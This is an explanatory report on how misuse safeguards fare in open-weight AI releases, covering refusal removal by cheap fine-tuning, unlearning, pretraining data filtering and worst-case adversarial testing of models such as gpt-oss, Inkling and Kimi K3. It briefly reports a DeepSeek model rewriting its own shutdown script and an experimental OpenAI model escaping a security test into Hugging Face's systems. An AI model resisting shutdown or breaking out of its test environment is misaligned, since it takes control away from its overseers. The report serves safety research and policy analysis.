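# Safeguards against misuse in commercial releases of open-weight AI models

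## How open-weight models are sold and why the usual safeguards do not travel with them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for anyone to download. The weights determine what the model produces for a given input, so anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and alter it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). This is too large for an ordinary laptop to run, but a company with enough servers can run it and, as the blog Interconnected points out, doesn't need any contact with Moonshot to do so.

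With closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the developer keeps the weights private. Outsiders can use the model only through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model.

People often call open-weight models "open source", a shorthand that Hall calls imprecise in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. In the looser sense, a model is open-source if its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. The stricter sense, which Lambert (2026) adopts in *Open Language Models*, also requires the developer to publish the training data and code. Current models from DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen family have standard permissive software licences (MIT and Apache 2.0) and meet only the looser definition. Kimi K3, which Moonshot describes as open-weight, meets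 neither because its licence puts conditions on some businesses.

These models are widely used. Hall cites a Mozilla count for August 2026 in which seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight.

### Four ways to earn money from published weights

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese developers, found that they earn money from open-weight models mostly indirectly. They give the model away to attract users and hope to steer some of those users to paid products and services.

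The simplest such service is access to the same model on the developer's own computers. DeepSeek publishes its weights under the MIT licence and also sells access through an API. Customers pay because running a large model takes hardware and staff, and because the price can be very low. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 test report from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates the cost of processing 100 million tokens (the word fragments providers bill by) in one of its tests. At the developers' advertised prices, this cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5. Hosting can still bring in substantial revenue. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026, a month after it released an earlier model, K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's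 annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026).

This arrangement is weak because anyone else with servers can host the same weights and compete with the developer. Moonshot responded with a revenue threshold in the terms for Kimi K3. Most businesses can use the model for free, but a company that sells access to models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected calls that figure "comically low", since nearly every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. In practice, the threshold works as a charge on hosts. On the day of the release, Willison reported that seven hosts were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price.

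MiniMax, another Chinese developer, restricts commercial use of its M2.7 model. The licence terms, as reproduced by BestHub, a site for software developers, allow free use for personal purposes and for non-commercial research and teaching. A company that wants to build a paid product on M2.7 must get permission from MiniMax, which can charge a fee.

Alibaba, China's leading cloud provider, earns money from its Qwen models mainly by building them into the systems it sells to companies and governments. Meinhardt and colleagues mention HP and AstraZeneca among the clients Alibaba cites. When they wrote in December 2025, it was still unclear how profitable this would be.

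These arrangements matter for misuse because they determine how much of the model's use the developer can see. A developer that sells hosting handles its customers' requests and can check them. A developer that sells a licence knows who the licensee is, but the requests go to machines the developer does not run. Most people who download the weights for free are not the developer's customers at all.

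### Who can see and stop what

Up to five parties can be involved in producing an answer from an open-weight model: the developer, the download site, the model host, the business customer and the end user.

The developer has full control of the model until release. After that, it still controls its own hosted service, where it can collect information about users. DeepSeek's privacy policy, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, allows it to collect approximate location from IP addresses and payment records from paying customers. The developer does not get this information from downloaded copies. Meinhardt and colleagues note that no central source has complete information on where open models end up, so researchers rely on download counts, numbers of modified versions and usage figures from some hosts.

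A download site such as Hugging Face can track what people upload and how often others download it, and it can remove a model, but it does not receive the prompts people give the model after downloading it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

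Model hosts are companies other than the developer that run the weights and sell access. Requests pass through their computers, so a host can require accounts, filter requests and keep logs much as the developer does on its own service, but it largely decides for itself whether to do so. AISI tested the cyberattack skills of GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4-Pro without using the developers' own services, and found its work "largely unimpeded by safeguards". That is weak evidence about hosts in general, since AISI does not say how it ran the models, but it shows that a user can use a model without passing the developer's checks. A government could also intervene through hosts and download sites. Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban on a dangerous model could reach both, and that most ordinary users depend on one or the other.

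The business customer builds a product on the model, such as a support assistant or a coding tool. It knows its users and the product's purpose, which the host usually does not, so it can block requests unrelated to that purpose. Hosts often give the customer responsibilities too. Databricks, a data-software company that offers Kimi models to corporate clients, makes each client responsible for following its terms of use, which forbid, among other things, using the models to build a competing model.

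The user, at the end of the chain, sees the answer and decides what to do with it. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately is host, customer and user at once, so nobody else can notice a harmful request or stop it.

### What counts as misuse

Developers' risk policies focus on two of the four kinds of misuse that matter most for a release: cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons.

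*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic ran on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. A researcher set the model to work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer.

DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 treats weapons in terms of barriers. As the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, describes it, the company asks whether a model makes any stage easier, from designing a chemical or biological weapon through obtaining it to releasing it. (The site also reports that the document disappeared from DeepSeek's website a day after publication; the account relies on copies that readers had saved.)

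The third kind is sexual abuse imagery, where the harm is already well established. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The fourth is fraud and impersonation, and the standard example is voice cloning. There is less evidence here of how much open models add to the risk. In an interview with Tech Brew (2024), the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani said the models had become more capable, but it was unclear how well society's existing defences against voice cloning would work.

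DeepSeek's policy covers two further domains, mass manipulation and loss of human control over AI, but neither abuse imagery nor ordinary fraud has a domain of its own. Any developer's policy is worth checking for this gap, because a model that is far from able to help with a weapon can pass tests for catastrophic abilities and still be good at producing abuse images or imitating a voice.

### The same request by two routes

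Suppose someone asks an open-weight model for working code to break into a company's network, first through the developer's hosted service and then using a copy downloaded to their own machine.

A hosted service receives each request from an account and filters it before it reaches the model. The model may still decline a request that gets through, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. If the model does answer, a second filter can block the answer before it reaches the user. The service can log the whole exchange, and the developer can close the account if the attempts continue. Anthropic does something like this for its closed models. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes automated screening of requests for hacking and biological weapons risks, and the power to shut accounts down.

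On the private copy, only the trained refusal remains.

| Control | Developer's hosted service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The developer can tie requests to an account and close it | The user needs no account to run the model |
| Filters | Software around the model checks requests and answers | No filter runs unless the user sets one up |
| Logs | The developer can review exchanges and spot repeated attempts | Any record stays with the user |
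| Patches | The developer can change the model or its filters for everyone at once | The copy stays as it is unless the user replaces it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | The copy keeps working |

Anyone with the weights can also cheaply train a model to stop refusing requests. Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3.

Some developers publish filters along with the weights. Casper and colleagues say that anyone who has the model can trivially disable these filters. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) lists protection against accidental harm and unsophisticated misusers among the filters' benefits, but not protection against determined attackers. It adds that other developers can build the filters into their products.

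In November 2026, Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model with and without the provider's safeguards. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the safeguards running and in 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The test measured the model's own conduct rather than its response to criminal requests, so the figures do not apply directly to misuse. But they do suggest that someone who judges a model by its hosted version may overestimate the safety of the downloadable one.

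The last two rows of the table matter most when a problem is found after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It has no equivalent remedy for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, which AISI thinks can slow a model's spread, but existing copies would keep working.

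The missing controls are to a large extent what customers want from open weights, not an oversight that a more careful developer could simply correct. AISI's 2026 report lists among the benefits that a company can run the model without returning any data to the provider, and that the provider cannot change or retire it. This also means that the provider has no log of how the model is used and cannot patch it or switch it off.

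The lack of a filter can also help people doing legitimate work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that the commercial American models Hugging Face first tried for its investigation refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

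## Safeguards built into the model during training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The model acquires most of its knowledge during this stage. In post-training, they use much smaller sets of examples to make it answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests.

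A developer can keep dangerous material out of the pretraining text (data filtering), train the model to decline harmful requests (refusal training), or try to erase knowledge the model already has (unlearning). All three safeguards are built into the weights, so every downloaded copy starts out with them, but they differ a good deal in how much additional training it takes to undo them.

### Refusal training

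The developer first decides which requests the model should decline. It then collects examples of such requests, along with harmless ones that look similar, and trains the model on a suitable answer to each. Many developers follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer then trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

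This changes what the model does with its knowledge but does not remove it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who described the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around capabilities that stay much the same. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a 2026 post by Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, reports that researchers have found that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of an answer.

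Refusal training takes little computing power compared with pretraining. Its main drawback is that the model can also refuse legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, such as those from security staff who need to analyse malicious code.

Refusal training doesn't last long once someone has the weights, as the case of GLM-5.3 showed, and Thinking Machines concluded that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard in an open-weight release. Refusals can also disappear by accident. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards, so a business that adapts a model to its own documents should retest its refusals afterwards.

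Some models do not refuse reliably even before anyone alters them. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, and its British counterpart, AISI, asked Kimi K3 to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and to attack a simulated corporate network. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning is an attempt to remove a model's knowledge of an unwanted subject. The developer prepares one set of texts on that subject and another on subjects the model should retain, then trains the model to do badly on the first set while maintaining its performance on the second.

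Methods differ in how they make the model do badly on the unwanted texts. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal representation of these texts towards a random pattern. Another, circuit breaking, adds small sets of trainable weights at several layers of the network. Training aims to make the activations (the numbers passing through the network) for harmful text point at right angles to the original ones, while keeping those for ordinary text the same. This is meant to scramble the model's processing of harmful material.

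In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attacks on the model and adjusts its weights to make those attacks less effective.

None of these defences has held up well. Their developers often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when outside teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones survive only several hundred steps, where each step updates the weights once on a small batch of text. AISI describes current methods as easy to undo in minutes with dozens of examples. One likely reason for the gap is that each method prepares the model for only a narrow class of attacks, and an outsider can choose a different one.

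The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues excluded TAR, a prominent tamper-resistant method, from their comparison for this reason, and because it needs a lot of computing power and is delicate to run.

Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and that nothing in the process arranges them so that a developer can later remove one. That is an argument for keeping unwanted knowledge out of a model during pretraining.

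### How Deep Ignorance filtered the training data

*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, is still the most detailed public test of data filtering in an open-weight language model. It examined whether a model trained without any text on biological threats would still lack that knowledge after being attacked.

The filter had two stages. In the first, an existing language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats, and software then searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training data. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this way, with almost no computation.

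The second stage was a classifier, a small model trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell threat-related biology from ordinary biology and general text. It scored each remaining document, and the filter removed those above a threshold. The classifier used computing equal to 0.83% of that used to train the language model. The share should be lower for a bigger model, because the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computing needed for training also rises with the number of weights.

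The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The final phase, covering the last 50 billion tokens, contained a higher proportion of instructional and specialist text. The team trained one model on the unfiltered text. For the "strong filter" model, it removed every document that the keyword search caught, without using the classifier. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in the final phase. The "weak filter" model had the same pretraining text, but the team used both the keyword search and the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%. The team replaced the removed documents with other text to keep the total the same.

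Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on the study, acknowledge that the keyword search removed many harmless documents when used alone.

The team measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and viral vectors. Experts wrote the questions as a proxy, harmless in themselves but correlated with knowledge that matters for biological weapons, so a good score does not show that a model could help someone build such a weapon. The questions are also easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

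The filtered models scored at about chance on that harder version. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. It did about as well as filtering at this point, and slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

The difference appeared when the team attacked the models by fine-tuning each one on two passes through the 24,453 threat-related documents, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. The filtered models learned some of the missing material but remained well below the unfiltered model. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with post-training defences. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which an ordinary customer might do, did not restore the missing material in the filtered models, but it soon made circuit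 breaking ineffective.

The conditions favoured the filter somewhat. Its keywords came from the document collection that accompanies the test questions, so the test covered the subject the team had built the filter for. The models were also small and had not been post-trained as chatbots.

The researchers also added false information about biological threats to the training text. This brought no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the threat questions. The researchers suspect that even false text familiarized the models with the subject's concepts.

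### Why 10,000 steps can cost $50

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with the few hundred that defeated earlier defences. Step counts are useful for comparing defences, but an attacker cares about how much time and money an attack takes.

The attack used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the text used to train the model. The four attack runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which anyone can rent. From this, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one run costs about $50. Even if that run does not restore everything, continuing it costs little. O'Brien and colleagues themselves point out that an attacker who can manage 100 steps already has the hardware, software and skill for thousands more.

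*Deep Ignorance* suggests that the main obstacle for an attacker may be getting the data. Producing the WMDP documents and test questions cost over $200,000, and an attacker who wants dangerous text rather than a harmless stand-in might need expert help to find and select it. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how large the obstacle is. It also depends on the developer not publishing the dangerous text itself. The *Deep Ignorance* team published its models and the text it trained them on, but withheld the documents that its filter had removed. A developer that wants to publish its training data, as the stricter definition of open source requires, can do the same.

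### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may not need to train the model at all. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A model connected to a search tool can retrieve such text itself.

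Circuit breaking helped even when the text was in the prompt, because it interferes with how the model handles the subject. Combining it with filtering also improved resistance to some other attacks. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

In 2025 the team played down this problem in a footnote, arguing that anyone who can give a model the right documents can also read them, so the model would add little. O'Brien (2026), the lead author, has since called this a mistake that came from thinking of models as chatbots. He writes that he knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same logic, an agent that can read a paper and carry out the work it describes could help someone who already has the paper.

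### Filters at Anthropic and OpenAI

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) carried out a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of identifying harmful documents. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet about each document was the most accurate method on test examples, but it was too expensive for an entire pretraining corpus, so they fine-tuned a much smaller model instead.

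Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, code or prose. Because random guessing scores 25%, Anthropic describes this as a one-third reduction in accuracy above chance. *Deep Ignorance* also found a reduction, but here the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and the team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

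The study also shows how hard it is to choose a filter in advance. When the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the documents that the smaller model had flagged, the resulting filter performed worse, and the trained model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained with no filtering. The authors think the artificial documents they used to compare their classifiers were too unlike real training text. This kind of error is expensive for a commercial developer, who may discover it only after a long training run.

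OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. Its documentation for gpt-oss, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), describes filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, but Casper and colleagues cite research by Wallace and colleagues that found the filtering ineffective. It is hard to say why, because developers rarely publish how much they removed or how. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining for competitive and copyright reasons.

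Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. Removing toxic or generally harmful text has not produced lasting safeguards, and in some experiments it made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests does not depend on any particular fact. If they are right, filtering would do little to prevent fraud and impersonation, which require fluent, convincing text more than rare knowledge.

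### Larger models and stronger filters

The models in *Deep Ignorance* are very small by commercial standards; Kimi K3 has roughly 400 times as many weights. Nobody has published a comparable experiment at that scale, but several results from 2026 show how the effects of filtering change as models grow.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to keep out medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a substitute for dangerous knowledge because models this small have no dangerous abilities to measure. The researchers filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, so they could remove a medical passage and keep the rest of the page. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than filtering whole documents.

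The effect grew with model size. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, although some researchers had worried that a model must understand a dangerous subject to recognize and decline questions about it.

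A larger initial loss of knowledge is not necessarily more durable. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much medical text was needed to bring a filtered model back to the level of an unfiltered one. The model with about a billion weights needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and the amount did not increase from the smallest model to the largest.

Their own method adds active suppression. They remove the most medical documents, up to a fifth of all the text, and set aside the most strongly medical of these. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step in the opposite direction on the set-aside text, which makes the model worse at predicting it. In a model with a billion weights, this raised the amount of text needed for recovery to 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as much as with filtering alone. Applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining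 raised it to only 150,000. Suppression damaged the model's ability in biology slightly more than filtering did, and did little damage to its general ability.

Two million tokens is still only about a hundredth of a percent of the text used to train that model, so even a twentyfold improvement over filtering is not a strong barrier. The two-million figure isn't directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because adapting to medical prose is probably easier than learning the answers to specialist questions. The trend is more encouraging, since the advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest.

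### Biology models trained without virus data

Developers already filter the training data of some commercially relevant models other than language models. Scientists use specialized biology models to predict how proteins and genomes behave, and developers usually publish the weights. Developers deliberately excluded virus data from two well-known examples. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells), and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

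Maiwald and colleagues, a team that includes researchers from AISI and Oxford, tested how well this works. They trained versions of ESM-2, an existing protein model, at five sizes up to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the team compared the rankings with laboratory results. Removing viral proteins clearly lowered the larger models' scores on viruses but barely affected their scores on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viruses widened with size, mainly because the unfiltered models kept improving.

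The loss varied widely between virus families. Most of it was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the unfiltered models did best. For the influenza family, filtering made almost no difference to the mutation rankings. A developer that reports only an average score could therefore mislead readers about which viruses its filter covers.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. The cost rose with model size but stayed below $80 in rented computing even for the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are already public, so data is not an obstacle either. The paper concludes that filtering is not a robust safeguard on its own and that it may be necessary to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data. Restricting the data for a few dangerous virus families might be worthwhile, because a model that had not seen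 a family did not become good at it by learning about others.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

Filtering works best when dangerous knowledge consists of facts that a model cannot work out for itself. Thinking Machines argues that much of biology is like this, because protocols, reagents and experimental results come from particular documents, and a model that has not seen those documents may be unable to infer what they contain. The company treats this as a hypothesis, since a capable enough model might reconstruct what the filter removed.

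Even in biology, hazardous knowledge is hard to separate from harmless knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. Anthropic's researchers found that a filter set too aggressively mainly damages the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

In computer security the overlap is much greater. To fix a flaw, a defender has to find it and understand how an attacker could use it, and attackers and defenders both need to read and write code well. Coding is also one of the main things customers pay for. A developer could remove descriptions of known attacks, but a model that understands software well may still be able to devise new ones. Casper and colleagues list the separation of offensive and defensive hacking skills as an open question.

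In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial open-weight model in the 3-trillion-weight class. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the simulated tasks it used for reinforcement learning, while retaining general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering removed less hacking ability than one generation of progress had added.

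O'Brien thinks those results look weak and worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution. He now says that his paper was too optimistic about filtering. In 2025 he was more hopeful about cybersecurity. He expected that removing offensive knowledge without harming ordinary programming would be difficult, but pointed out that he had once thought the same about biology.

Some researchers are looking for ways to avoid deleting useful knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* proposes keeping hazardous sentences in the training text, putting a special marker before them, and training the model to refuse questions about them. This may suit a hosted model, but in an open-weight release it has the same weakness as refusal training, because the knowledge remains in the weights. Chen and colleagues raise the same objection to an older technique that also labels text instead of removing it.

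Another approach, better suited to commercial releases, is to confine dual-use knowledge during training to a small, separate part of the weights, which the developer can remove before publication. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, this yields two models from one training run. A company could offer the complete model to vetted customers, such as security firms or biology laboratories, through a hosted service and publish the reduced one. Anyone who downloads the reduced model could still try to train the missing skills back in, so the company would need to know how much such training can restore before it publishes.

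## Testing the model with its safeguards removed

A developer can find out what an attacker could get from a model by attacking it before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. One test required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version OpenAI intended to publish scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had retrained to comply and trained further in biology scored above the human expert baseline of 20%.

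Developers had assessed earlier open-weight releases by reporting how often the model, as shipped, refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) identify this as the key flaw in those assessments in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, so a determined attacker may use an altered version of the model.

### Ability and willingness

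A model that does badly on a harmful task may be unable to do it or may have refused to try, and the score alone doesn't show which. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, had this problem when it compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The refusals don't show that Claude is bad at hacking. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, and its ability was only a few months behind that of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

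A model that agrees to every request may still lack the skill to be dangerous. In OpenAI's hacking tests, gpt-oss never refused, but it could not complete any simulated network attack without hints.

Refusals in an open-weight model still affect people who use it unmodified, including casual misusers who would not know how to retrain it. But these people can also download one of the thousands of copies on Hugging Face that others have altered. If they do, only the limits of the model's abilities restrict what they can use it for.

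### What a worst-case test involves

A worst-case test is meant to measure how much harm a model could help cause without its safeguards. The developer first chooses which harms to test for. OpenAI's risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself. For gpt-oss, OpenAI concentrated on biology and cyberattacks because it judged that the model was far from a dangerous level of self-improvement and that a little more training was unlikely to change this.

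The developer then needs a version that does not refuse. Its refusal rate should be close to zero. Its scores on ordinary tests should be about the same as before, because a clumsy alteration can damage a model and make it look harmless. OpenAI's altered copy refused almost nothing and did as well as the original on graduate-level science questions.

How far a developer goes beyond removing refusals depends on the attacker it has in mind. OpenAI assumed a skilled team that could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Such a team could also train the model in a dangerous subject, so OpenAI did the same in its tests.

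Someone misusing the model would not rely on its memory alone, so a realistic test also gives the model a web browser for biology questions and a computer terminal for hacking tasks, with enough time and attempts to use them.

The last step is to compare the model with others. If people can already download something equally capable, a new model gives misusers little that they did not have. The risk it adds beyond what is already available is called its marginal risk. Comparison with the best closed models is also useful because their developers have often assessed them against a danger threshold. If the new model does worse than a closed model that is below the threshold, it is probably below it too.

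### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested a nearly final version of the larger of its two gpt-oss models. It compared the model with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with closed models, mainly its own o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests.

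Four of the biology tests were OpenAI's own or adapted by it.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss compared with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point above o3, similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | 20% | Below o3, no clear difference from the three open models |
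| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing faults in unpublished protocols | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Below o3, clearly above the open models |

OpenAI wrote the last of these for the study. Biologists supplied protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering or searching. gpt-oss remained worse than the experts at finding faults in protocols, even after extra training aimed at this weakness.

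OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues say that gpt-oss may add slightly to what downloadable models could already do in biology but does not significantly advance the frontier, and that the findings contributed to the decision to release it.

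The hacking results were weaker. OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text, and tested it on separate, professional-level challenges. The extra training raised the score by less than the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. In five simulated networks, all the models scored 0% unless OpenAI gave them hints.

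In most of its failures, the model misjudged time limits, made mistakes with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. These weaknesses are less reassuring than a lack of hacking knowledge would be, because developers work on them to make their models more useful to ordinary customers. A later model could therefore become much better at attacks without any training in them.

An attacker can also retry after failing. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They think this many attempts may be feasible for someone using their own machines to search public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

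OpenAI did not retrain the competing open models, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. A better-prepared attacker might also get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. OpenAI's training data for the study was limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Its tools were basic, and it did not try to put back the biology text that it had filtered out of pretraining.

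The researchers point out a further weakness in comparing a model with existing ones. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass, but the small increases can still add up to a dangerous level of capability. They recommend also assessing a model's absolute ability.

### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field in March 2026, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported an adversarial fine-tuning test before release. Thinking Machines has since reported one for Inkling and Inkling-Small.

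The company's internal tests covered three areas. The first was what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second was harmful requests more generally, including some where the model could use tools. The third used text, image and audio prompts in 17 languages, and mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, so a model that refused everything would do badly.

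Four outside organizations had access before release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the models, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model itself.

Thinking Machines then trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its weapons and hacking tests. These versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that a release was unlikely to add material risk.

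This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's study. Thinking Machines published no scores, so outsiders cannot judge how close the comparison was. It describes training the models to comply, but not training them to be better at biology or hacking, which a well-funded attacker might also do. It ran only the weapons and hacking tests on the altered versions, so there is no comparable result for fraud. Its summary of the outside testing says that testers did not identify abilities that would add meaningfully to the risk from existing open models or, where relevant, did not find the safeguards meaningfully weaker. Only the finding about abilities still applies once someone has removed the safeguards.

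The company did consider whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, which a test of ability can miss. It concluded that neither model meaningfully broadened access, mainly because people could already download models that were as strong or stronger.

### Kimi K3 in the British and American tests

Outside testers usually have less time and access than the developer, but they have no product to sell. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before its promised deadline for releasing the weights.

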